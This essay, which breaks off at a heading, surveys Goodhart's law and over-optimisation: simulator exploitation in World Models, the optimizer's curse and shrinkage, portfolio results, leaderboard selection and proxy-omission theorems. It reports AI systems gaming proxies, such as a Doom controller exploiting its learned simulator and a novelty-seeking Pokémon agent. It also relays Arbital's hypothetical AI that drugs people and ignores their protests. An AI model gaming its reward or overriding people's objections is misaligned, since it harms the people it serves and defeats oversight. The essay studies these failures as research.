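# Over-optimisation against imperfect models: the general argument behind Goodhart's law

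## What it means to optimise against an imperfect model

Goodhart's law is the popular name for a family of failures that begin when people pursue something they can measure instead of what they want. A school authority that wants educated children tracks their test scores, and an engineer who wants a strong bridge ranks candidate designs with a computer model. The measure or model is usually a decent guide, but it is wrong in places, and a hard search for the highest score tends to end up in those places. Statisticians, economists, machine-learning researchers and philosophers have all described this pattern, but they disagree about what causes it, how much damage it does and what would prevent it.

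### A controller that put out fireballs

An unusually literal case comes from *World Models*, in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tested whether a program could learn a video game entirely inside a learned simulation of it and then play the real game. They used a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player only has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

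Their system had three parts. One neural network compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die in it. The third part was a tiny controller with 1,088 parameters, which chose a move from the compressed frame and the world model's internal state. An evolutionary algorithm tried many controllers in the simulation and favoured the ones that survived longest. They tested the result in the real game only at the end.

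In early runs, the controller did very well by moving in a way that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made it fizzle out. Neither movement would work in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber give two explanations. The world model had seen only random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play seldom reaches. The controller could also read the world model's internal state, which is a bit like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

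To remedy this, they made the simulation noisier. The world model produces a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the simulation draws from it. They trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each controller 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
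| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A player making random moves scored 210 ± 108, and the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time scored 820 ± 58. So anyone who had picked among the five settings by simulated score would have chosen the one that did worst in reality, which did no better than random play.

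At a temperature of 0.10, however, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the player does, because the simulation never draws the less likely branch in which a fireball appears. Almost any controller therefore survives in the simulation. That row shows a broken simulator more than an ingenious exploit. The fizzling fireballs are clearer evidence of a search finding a flaw. The table also varies the model but not the amount of training, so it doesn't show whether longer training would have lowered the real scores.

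Agents trained in learned simulations still do this, though not always. In *PlayWorld* (2026), several robot policies fine-tuned in a learned video model drifted into actions that scored well in the model but failed in reality. By contrast, a policy in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), trained only on long simulated matches of a team battle game, won 70.2% of its real matches from one side of the map.

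### The argument in steps

The same thing can happen with any score and any search. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, stresses that the search can be entirely neutral. It needs no malice and no cunning, only a preference for high scores. In steps:

1. Somebody has a *goal*, meaning what they really want, whether or not anyone can measure it.
2. They cannot score their options by the goal, so they use a *proxy*: a measure, a rating or the output of a model. The proxy is wrong about some options. The *error* for an option is the difference between what the proxy says of it and what it is worth by the goal.
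3. They search the options and take the one with the highest proxy score. An option can score high because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and the search rewards both alike.
4. Overrated options therefore crowd the top of the ranking, and the winner's score owes more to error than a typical option's does.

In the Doom experiment, the goal was survival in the real game, and the proxy was survival in the simulation. The error for the controller trained at 0.10 was about 1,900 time steps.

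The argument does need errors that differ from option to option. A thermometer that reads two degrees high every day still picks out the hottest day of the year. Harm comes from errors that change the ranking, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its formal definition on exactly that. Write J(π) for the average total reward of a policy π, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

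J_model(π) > J_model(π′) while J_reality(π′) > J_reality(π).

The paper proves that over the set of all policies, including those that change with time, every model that ranks policies differently from reality gets at least one pair backwards, unless it rates all policies the same. Essentially the same is true of large but more restricted sets of policies. This is a strong result about whether harmful errors exist, but it shows little about their consequences, because one inverted pair satisfies the definition and could consist of two mediocre policies that no search would ever choose.

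In the Doom case, the scoring rule rightly rewarded staying alive, and the problem was in the predictions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, distinguishes such cases from those in which the reward itself is badly chosen. In one example of a bad reward, a developer rewarded a program playing Pokémon Red for reaching screens it had not seen before, hoping that it would explore. The program settled in a corner of the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing slightly new images.

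For the general argument, a wrong model and a wrong reward are both proxies with errors, and the distinction matters only when someone has to fix one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows mathematically how to rewrite any case of a wrong model as a case of a wrong reward, although the reverse does not always work.

### Pressure, levelling off and reversal

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a search selects, which depends on how many options it compares, how long it trains and how high it sets the threshold. More pressure usually means more error in the proxy's score for the winner, but it can also mean a better winner. In the simplest model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Suppose the noise averages zero and has the same spread as the goal. If we take the option with the best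 proxy score out of ten, it is on average about 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical option by the goal, and the proxy overrates it by the same amount. With a thousand options, both figures rise to about 2.3.

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value can be worse than choosing at random when the worst options are also the hardest to estimate. Arbital's entry describes ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased, but one of the five bad actions has the highest estimate about nine times in ten. Choosing by the estimates therefore loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for choosing at random.

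The four steps don't determine what happens to the goal. In *levelling off*, further optimisation adds little or nothing to the goal, and in *reversal*, it lowers it. *Over-optimisation* covers both cases and means raising the proxy beyond the point at which the goal stops improving. Manheim and Garrabrant don't separate the two when they describe metrics that people push until more optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". The difference would matter a good deal to a hospital manager, because levelling off wastes effort but isn't urgent to stop, whereas in reversal the people working hardest on the number are harming the goal.

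### How this differs from the popular version

Most people learn the idea from one sentence: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it, reworking a line by Keith Hoskin, in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper about the audit of British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the sentence as a paraphrase of two earlier claims, one by the social scientist Donald Campbell and the other by the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975.

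Strathern's sentence describes a measure that becomes unreliable after someone adopts it as a target, usually because people change their behaviour in response. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and then announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. The students ask more questions, which makes the lessons worse.

The general argument does not require anyone to react to being optimised against. Neither the simulated monsters nor the ten actions in Arbital's example did. The proxy doesn't have to get worse either. It can be as accurate across the whole range of options as it was before the search began, and still be badly wrong about the option the search picked. The general argument is therefore broader than the slogan, and the problem it describes is harder to deal with in one respect. An institution can try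 to stop people from gaming its targets by keeping them secret, but secrecy does nothing about errors that a search finds by itself.

### Four types

Scott Garrabrant proposed sorting these failures into four types, which he and David Manheim then worked out in more detail. Basketball has examples of all four. Suppose a coach wants good players and chooses them by height.

- *Regressional*: selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise in it. The tallest players in a league are good, but the best player is probably not among them.
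- *Extremal*: at extreme values of the proxy, the relationship that held for ordinary cases breaks down. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not lead to the goal. A team issues its players with high-heeled shoes.
- *Adversarial*: another party with aims of its own exploits the proxy. A college player who wants a professional contract has himself listed at seven feet.

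Regressional and extremal failures need only selection. Causal failures require whoever is in charge to intervene in the system, and adversarial failures require a second agent. In practice the types mix. The Doom controller is mainly an extremal case, of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. The world model was roughly right about the situations in its training data, but the search moved away from them. Extremal failures can also arise when the proxy tracks the goal well up to some boundary and badly beyond it, sometimes because the measuring instrument becomes inaccurate there. For example, a wind gauge that tracks a breeze well but under-reads above its design limit will mislead anyone who selects for high wind.

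Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional type the most fundamental of the four and say that it cannot be avoided, since an inexact measure always diverges from the goal somewhere in the tail. But in their simple model it does little harm, because options with higher proxy scores are still better on average. The chooser's main mistake is to overestimate how good the chosen option will be.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional type is not an instance of Goodhart's law, and that the taxonomy omits several failures that arise when one person sets a task and another carries it out. The first objection has some force if Goodhart's law means Strathern's sentence, because the measure has not changed in a regressional case. But the regressional effect occurs whatever it is called, so a theory of over-optimisation has to account for it.

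### What remains in dispute

People who accept all four steps still disagree about why the errors get exploited. If they are chance errors in a set of estimates, a statistician who knows their typical size can correct for them before choosing. This correction doesn't help if the proxy leaves out something people care about, because the search may eliminate it entirely to raise the score slightly. Economists have studied how people act once a policy relies on a regularity in their behaviour. Philosophers more often worry that a score can gradually replace the value it stood for, until the people using it no longer notice any error.

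The gain can keep growing, level off or reverse. In the first worked example above it kept growing, while in the second the chooser ended up worse off than someone picking at random. According to Arbital's entry, nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions that determine which outcome occurs. How alarmed to be about a particular target depends partly on whether the gain levels off or reverses, since a large gap between proxy and goal is compatible with either.

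The most practical disagreement is over whether to optimise less or improve the model. Arbital favours research on *mild optimisation*, which means searching less hard for the top score, but warns that a search could find any loophole in the definition of "mild". Ha and Schmidhuber suggested improving the model by sending the trained controller back into the real game to collect new data, so that the world model could learn about the places the controller actually goes. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* reports a gain of 9.2 percentage points in real win rate from a training loop of this sort. Improving the model requires checking the proxy against the goal often enough to find where it is wrong, and a school authority may have to wait twenty years to make that check.

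## The view that better estimates cure the problem

Statisticians and decision analysts are often the least alarmed by over-optimisation. They think that someone who picks the top-scoring option and is then disappointed misread the score but did nothing wrong by picking the top option. If she first corrects each score for its probable error, she can keep choosing the best option and should welcome having more to choose from.

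### Why unbiased estimates still disappoint

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered decision analysts, who estimate what a client's options are worth and recommend one. They argued that even if an analyst's estimates are *unbiased*, meaning neither too high nor too low on average, a client who is recommended the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. They named this effect the *optimizer's curse*.

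In the simplest case, every option is worth zero and the errors in the estimates follow a standard normal distribution. Any single estimate then averages zero, but selecting the highest raises the average to 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with ten, and 3.24 with a thousand.

Luck matters less when the options' true values differ, because errors are less likely to change which option looks best. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If neighbouring values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and her estimate for whichever option she picks is 0.54 too high on average. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. Because of a simulation mistake, the original paper had put the two overestimates at 0.22 and 0.05, so the overestimate shrinks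 more slowly as the options spread apart than the paper first reported.

### The correction

Now let the true values vary as well, around an average of zero and with the same spread as the errors. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, and neither part tends to be larger than the other. An estimate of 3 therefore reflects, on average, 1.5 of real value and 1.5 of luck, and the analyst should halve it. More generally, if true values have mean m and variance τ², and errors have variance σ², then

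corrected estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

This is Bayesian *shrinkage*. The analyst starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the value of options of this sort, chosen before she looks at any particular one. She then pulls each estimate towards the prior's mean. The noisier the estimate, the harder she pulls. Smith and Winkler call this "disciplined skepticism".

| Options compared | Highest estimate, if all are worth 0 | Highest estimate, if true values vary | The same estimate, halved | True value of the option chosen |
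|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The last two columns agree, so on average the chosen option is worth exactly what the analyst now expects. That holds for a thousand options as well as for three, and she doesn't need to know how many she compared. Searching more options also keeps improving the result, as it did in Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay that sets out to build a model in which optimising a proxy does harm, accepts this at the start. It quotes a commenter who wrote that, with unrelated noise of roughly constant size, "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy."

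The analyst may not know how much the true values vary, but she can often work it out from the estimates. If the estimates have a variance of 2 and she knows that her errors have a variance of 1, the remaining variance of 1 must come from real differences. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" gave much the same hierarchical answer a year after Smith and Winkler's paper and received three citations in the next twenty years.

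### Options with noisier estimates

Halving every estimate doesn't change the ranking of the options, so the analyst picks the same one and expects less of it. The correction changes her decision only when some estimates are noisier than others, which in practice they usually are.

A very noisy estimate is as likely to be far too low as far too high, but options are usually chosen when their estimates are too high. Someone who compares many options at face value therefore chooses too many poorly understood ones. Suppose a firm's projects return 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The firm has studied one project closely and estimates its return at 13, with a standard error of 1. It knows little about another, whose return it estimates at 16, with a standard error of 4. The formula keeps 80% of the first project's lead over the average but only 20% of the second's. The corrected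 estimates are 12.4 and 11.2, so the first project is the better choice.

The same step fixes Arbital's example of ten actions, in which choosing by the raw estimates did worse than choosing at random. The ten values have a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. The highest estimate among the five bad actions is typically about $96, which shrinks to about −$3. The highest among the five good actions shrinks only from about $12.30 to $12. A chooser who knew the mean, the standard deviation and the size of the errors would almost always take a good action and gain $10, instead of losing about $17.

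So the maximiser has an answer even when the search has backfired. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* brought this answer from decision analysis to a wider readership. The answer appeals to anyone who thinks a donor should simply find the best charity, but it requires reliable knowledge of the errors in the estimates.

### The record in finance

For decades, investors have been testing whether they can get such knowledge. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz published a method for choosing a portfolio. The investor supplies each asset's expected return, its variance and its covariance with every other asset, and the method finds the mix with the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. For 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 350 numbers, usually from past returns. The method then tends to put the most money into assets whose returns happened to be high in the sample,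 or whose risks happened to look low.

Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, called this the method's major problem. He wrote that the method tends to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs, and that without constraints it can do worse than putting the same amount into every asset. He recommended adjusting the inputs, limiting the weights and using priors, rather than abandoning optimisation. Smith and Winkler later prescribed something close to this.

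DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested whether such remedies work. They ran 14 versions of the method, including several designed to reduce estimation error, on seven datasets. No version consistently beat the rule of splitting the money equally among N assets, which investors call 1/N. They calculated that, with returns like those of the US stock market, the method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

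Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the exercise with returns up to 2023. At each date the method could use only the previous ten years of data. They compared portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. In the table, the first column of figures shows the Markowitz portfolio fitted and scored on the same data, and the other columns use returns from after the fitting.

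| Dataset | Markowitz, same data | Markowitz, later data | Markowitz with Bayesian shrinkage, later data | Equal weights, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 sectors | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Eight countries and a world index | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| US market, size and value portfolios | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| US shares by size and value, plus one factor | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
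| US shares by size and value, plus four factors | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

The optimizer's curse causes the drop from the first column to the second, although trading costs explain some of it. Shrinkage improves on the plain method in every row, but never by much. Equal weighting still does better than shrinkage in four of the six rows, though chance could easily explain its lead in all of them except the industry data.

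Other results in the study are more favourable to the maximiser. When Gelmini and Uberti used all the data available at each date instead of the latest ten years, the plain method's ratio on the industry data rose from 0.06 to 0.39. The version with shrinkage then beat equal weighting on four of the six datasets, at the 10% significance level or better. In the ten-year tests, they found 19 significant wins over equal weighting, compared with five in the original study, and suggested that more volatile markets explain the difference. But the 19 wins came from 72 comparisons, of which about seven would reach that level by luck if no method had any real advantage, and no method won on every dataset.

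That fits the argument in Kritzman, Page and Turkington's *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the poor results come from estimating expected returns from short, rolling samples, which often produces implausible figures. They report that optimised portfolios usually beat equal weighting even with simple inputs, provided they are more sensible, and Kritzman and colleagues (2025) still defend that conclusion. CFA Institute's *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, a summary of later research, likewise notes that the criticism is strongest when critics assume that investors have very little forecasting skill.

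Michaud still disputes Kritzman's 2006 argument, made with two worked examples, that the talk of error maximisation was hype. In a comment on that paper, Michaud (2019) used its eight-country example to simulate the results for an investor who had to estimate the inputs. At the middle of three risk-aversion settings, the optimised portfolio had an estimated utility of 3.3 but an actual utility of 1.3, compared with 3.0 for equal weighting. Michaud runs a firm with its own optimisation method, and his simulated investor had only 60 months of returns, the kind of short sample that Kritzman and colleagues object to. Both sides could therefore be right about the cases they tested.

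The maximiser can also claim equal weighting as a special case. If an investor's estimates contain no information, full shrinkage makes all the assets look alike, and equal weights are then optimal. But it is hard to know in advance how much information the estimates contain. Bowei Li examined 13 strategies whose inventors claimed that they beat equal weighting. All 13 do so on the dataset of US share portfolios that papers in this field usually use, but the result is reversed across many other datasets. The last two rows of the table above come from the same family of US share portfolio data. Researchers can mislead themselves when they keep trying strategies on one dataset and publish those that win, because they too are choosing the highest of many estimates.

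### Private tests on a public leaderboard

AI developers ran into the same problem in 2025. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical model of the kind used to rate chess players turns the votes into a score for each AI model, and those scores had become the most widely cited ranking in the industry.

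*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were privately testing many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and publishing a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta had 27 such variants on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. The expected value of the largest of several estimated scores is higher than the expected value of any one of them, as long as the estimates vary at all, so the published score is subject to the optimizer's curse.

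To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Even so, a company could gain a few places by entering one model twice. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, but some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

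The paper's simulation is weaker evidence. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in another that testing twenty raises it by about 50. LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the effect depends on how much the variants differ, and that the simulation's figure for this was arbitrary. By LMArena's own analysis, a company that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points once the winner has 3,000 votes, and this advantage shrinks to zero as new votes come in. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the chosen model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is good.

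Neither side is neutral, since many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But the two sides are partly discussing different things. Choosing the best of 27 variants tends to produce a better model, just as the analyst got a better option by choosing from a thousand, but it also inflates the winning score. LMArena's fresh votes correct the inflation without a prior, because the company picks its winner using one set of votes and the site scores it using another, whose errors did not influence the choice. Early publicity based on the first score is harder to take back. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies did not address the point he found most interesting, which was that the site encourages companies to game it if they can test dozens of models and publish only the best score. He added that the hidden scores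 would help outsiders judge how well each company is doing. Those scores would also show how widely a company's variants differ, which an outsider would need to know to shrink the winning score.

Collecting more votes can't remove an error that all the voters share. Singh and colleagues trained a model with different amounts of data from LMArena. When that data made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks LMArena's rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI model, so the result isn't evidence about scores from human voters. But if a similar effect exists on the live site, more votes would only measure it more precisely.

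### When the correction is wrong too

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that corrected estimates are guaranteed not to disappoint only if the prior matches the real distribution of values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the name "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law, thinks a wide search makes this problem much worse. Arbital's entry argues that if the prior or the estimated variances are badly wrong for even a few options, a search over a very large space will tend to find those options.

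In a variant of the earlier example, the analyst still halves every estimate, but one option in a hundred has errors ten times as large as the rest, and she doesn't know that such options exist. With only ten options to compare, she seldom meets one, and her choice is worth about 1.05 on average, hardly less than before. With a thousand, one of these options nearly always has the highest estimate, typically about 15. She halves it and expects about 7.5, but her choice is worth only about 0.2 on average, much less than if she had compared just ten.

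Her errors were *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values were much more common than under a normal distribution. A maximiser will say that she should have noticed. On her own assumptions, an estimate of 15 is more than ten standard deviations from the mean, and she would have dismissed it if her prior had allowed for an occasional wild error. That prior would rescue her here, but it is another model that could be wrong somewhere, and a still larger search could turn up options where it is wrong. Whether that ruins the choice depends on how big the remaining flaws are compared with the real differences between options, which she can't tell from the estimates alone.

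Arbital's entry mainly concerns AI systems that may be wrong about the goal itself. A designer might tell such a system that its current goal is only an estimate, and to act cautiously where that estimate is uncertain. The designer must then formally define the target being estimated and hope that it matches what people want. Learning will close the gap between the estimate and the target, but not any gap between the target and what people want.

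The entry gives an example in which the designer defines human values by reference to human brains, and gets the definition slightly wrong. At first the system knows little about brains, so it takes human protests as evidence and behaves cautiously. Later it learns exactly how brains work, concludes that it should feed people heroin to meet the target as defined, and stops treating their protests as evidence. Its uncertainty had protected people until it learned more. A designer could make the system so uncertain that it never underestimates the danger, but then it might never act.

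### Armstrong's reply

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks people give up on maximising too soon. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* he imagines an agent with a budget of 1,000 to divide among 1,005 variables, all starting at zero. The agent knows five variables that humans care about. It also knows that humans care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which ones. Returns diminish, so spending 200 on a variable raises it only to about 14.

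An agent that maximises the average of the five known variables allocates 200 to each and ignores the rest. Armstrong's remedy is to include the agent's uncertainty about the other variables in the calculation. Each unknown variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, and the agent maximises the expected average over all 105 that humans care about. If every variable is equally easy to raise, the agent now allocates about 67 to each known variable and about 0.67 to each of the others, so two-thirds of the budget goes to variables it previously ignored.

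Armstrong is not satisfied with this version, because when he makes some variables 40 times as hard to raise, the agent almost abandons them. He therefore also tells it that, for humans, losing any one important thing would be very bad. The agent now maximises the expected *minimum* of the 105 variables. If there are at least 40 of these harder variables, at least one of them almost certainly matters, so the agent looks after all 1,005. It still maximises expected value, but much more carefully.

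Uncertainty about the true goal does not by itself make an agent careful. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance to one goal and 40% to another, and has 100 units to spend. If each goal's value rises in proportion to spending, the agent should put everything into the first goal, which leaves a 40% chance that the true goal gets nothing. If each goal's value rises with the square root of spending, the agent should split the money roughly 69 to 31.

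*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a direct answer to Armstrong, expands on this weakness. It argues that a weighted mixture of slightly wrong goals is just another slightly wrong goal, so there is no clear reason to think it is safe to optimise hard. Unless the true goal carries more than half the weight, the best compromise among the others might sacrifice it completely. Bayesian methods also generally need the truth to be among the hypotheses from the start. The essay favours *calibration*, which means checking estimates against outcomes until no systematic error remains. It accepts that calibration would help a lot with ordinary noise but little with extreme cases that nobody has met before.

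In the discussion below the essay, Armstrong agrees that the truth has to be among the hypotheses. He rejects the fear that the agent will sacrifice a goal with less than half the weight, saying it applies only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing one key variable is disastrous, and the agent knows this, it will hold back from sacrificing any candidate. Both sides agree that such information reduces the problem, but Armstrong says it isn't clear that it can remove the problem completely. His agent also began with a complete list of the variables that humans might care about, and he counts the lack of such a list among the main challenges for his approach.

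## The view that whatever the measure omits is sacrificed

Armstrong's agent could protect only the variables on its list. On one view, optimising a proxy usually does harm because the proxy leaves out something of value. If that thing uses resources that could instead raise the proxy score, strong enough optimisation will divert them.

A school could measure arithmetic perfectly and still neglect curiosity, so correcting for chance errors doesn't help. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's informal version of the idea, that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This version leaves open when that happens and whether the extreme values do harm.

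### A model of scarcity

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who asks a robot to improve the world but can describe only part of what she wants. The model has five parts:

- A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each feature she cares about. More of any feature is better, other things being equal.
- Resources are limited. A function C gives the cost of each state minus the budget, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. More of any feature always costs more.
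- Each feature has a floor, which is the lowest value it can take.
- The proxy depends on only J of the L features, where J is smaller than L, and it rises with each of those J.
- The robot moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model doesn't specify the route.

They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and the quality of engagement.

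Suppose the site starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the robot shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with 5 units of each. But the proxy is highest with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, which brings the total down to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the true value also rose at first and later fell, whichever two features they put in the proxy.

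### Why omitted features fall to the floor

Their first theorem is that if the process settles in some state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the robot has settled in a state where an omitted feature, say diversity, is still above its floor.
2. Lower diversity slightly. The proxy stays the same, because diversity isn't in it. The cost goes down, because every feature costs something.
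3. Spend the savings on a little more of a measured feature, such as revenue. As long as the increase is small enough, the new state stays within the budget.
4. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than the old one. So the old state did not maximise the proxy, and the robot would not have settled there.

The proof does not depend on how much the omitted feature contributes to the true value, so the feature is sacrificed even if it is worth more than all the measured ones together.

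Neth points out that the proof also holds when the measured features aren't valuable. A funder who wants discoveries might count papers, because good laboratories usually produce plenty of both. If discoveries and papers compete for the same hours, maximising papers reduces discoveries to their minimum. This could explain why a correlation that held for years can vanish once people optimise one of the two quantities.

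Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem unsurprising and say that the final state may not even be bad. If the omitted features hardly matter, a world without them could still be the best one available. They need a further assumption about value to conclude that things are worse when the omitted features are at their lowest possible values.

### The compactness condition

They assume that, for every level of value u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u is *compact*. In this setting, a compact set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. So if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result either violates that constraint or is worth less than u. The definition doesn't include the floors.

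Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if three things are true:

- The value gained per unit of cost never rises as a feature grows, and tends to zero.
- Value and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each feature.
- The cost of an extra unit of any feature never drops below some positive minimum.

Their main theorem is that compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. Unlimited harm here means that, for any level of value u, any proxy of the kind described and any feature it omits, optimising the proxy brings the true value to u or lower if the floor for that feature is low enough.

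The argument that compactness leads to harm builds on the first proof. Consider all the feasible states worth at least u. Because they form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. If the omitted feature's floor is low enough, the robot can reduce that feature further from this state in exchange for more of a measured one, which raises the proxy above the score of every state worth at least u. A robot that keeps approaching the maximum must therefore eventually stay in states worth less than u. Since u can be any number, only the floors limit the loss.

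The theorem therefore guarantees harm only when the floors are low enough, and they may not be. In the recommendation example, the total never falls below 14.1 at the proxy's maximum, however low the floors are. Resource use depends on the squares of the features, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. So the example doesn't quite fit the model's assumption that more of a feature always uses more resources.

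### Neth's example

Neth keeps the model and the first theorem but thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. His main example has two features, x and y, which could stand for happiness and beauty. Both have a floor of 0. The true value is x + y, the limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

and the proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. Each additional unit of a feature doubles what that feature costs. The best feasible state is therefore an even split, with x and y both at about 3.32 and a true value of 6.64. The proxy is highest when y is 0 and x is about 4.25.

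Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. A natural route to the end state is to spend the four spare units on x first and cut y only when they run out, though the theorem doesn't specify a route.

| State (x, y) | Resources used | Proxy, x | True value, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 20 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 6 |
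| (4.17, 1) | 20 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The first gain in happiness does not reduce beauty, but gaining the last 0.25 units of x reduces y by 2 units. This is a clear case of reversal, even though the proxy measures happiness correctly throughout.

If the process starts at (2, 2) instead, it reaches the same end state, since the proxy and the constraint haven't changed. But maximising the proxy now raises the true value slightly, from 4 to 4.25, even though the example satisfies the compactness condition. The floor under y prevents the loss. If beauty could fall to −1, the same process would end with a true value of about 3.29. Neth concludes that compactness is too weak a condition, because it shows only that optimisation would do harm if the floors were low.

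He compares the start with the end, but the route matters too. If the optimiser again uses spare resources first, it goes from (2, 2) to (4, 2), where the true value is 6, before it starts cutting beauty. Someone who checks only at the end would see a small gain of 0.25 and might call the policy a success, although most of the gain reached at (4, 2) has been lost.

Neth also thinks compactness is too strong a condition, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than some value u, then the set of feasible states worth at least u contains every feasible state. When the floors are disregarded, beauty in these states can be minus a million or any lower number, so the set is unbounded and the condition fails.

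But a limit on how bad things can get doesn't remove the problem. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all the states as before. Maximising happiness still leads from (3, 3) to the worse state (4.25, 0). It would be odd if a condition for harm depended on which scale someone used to describe the same ranking. Some philosophers also prefer bounded scales because unbounded ones cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty.

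### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

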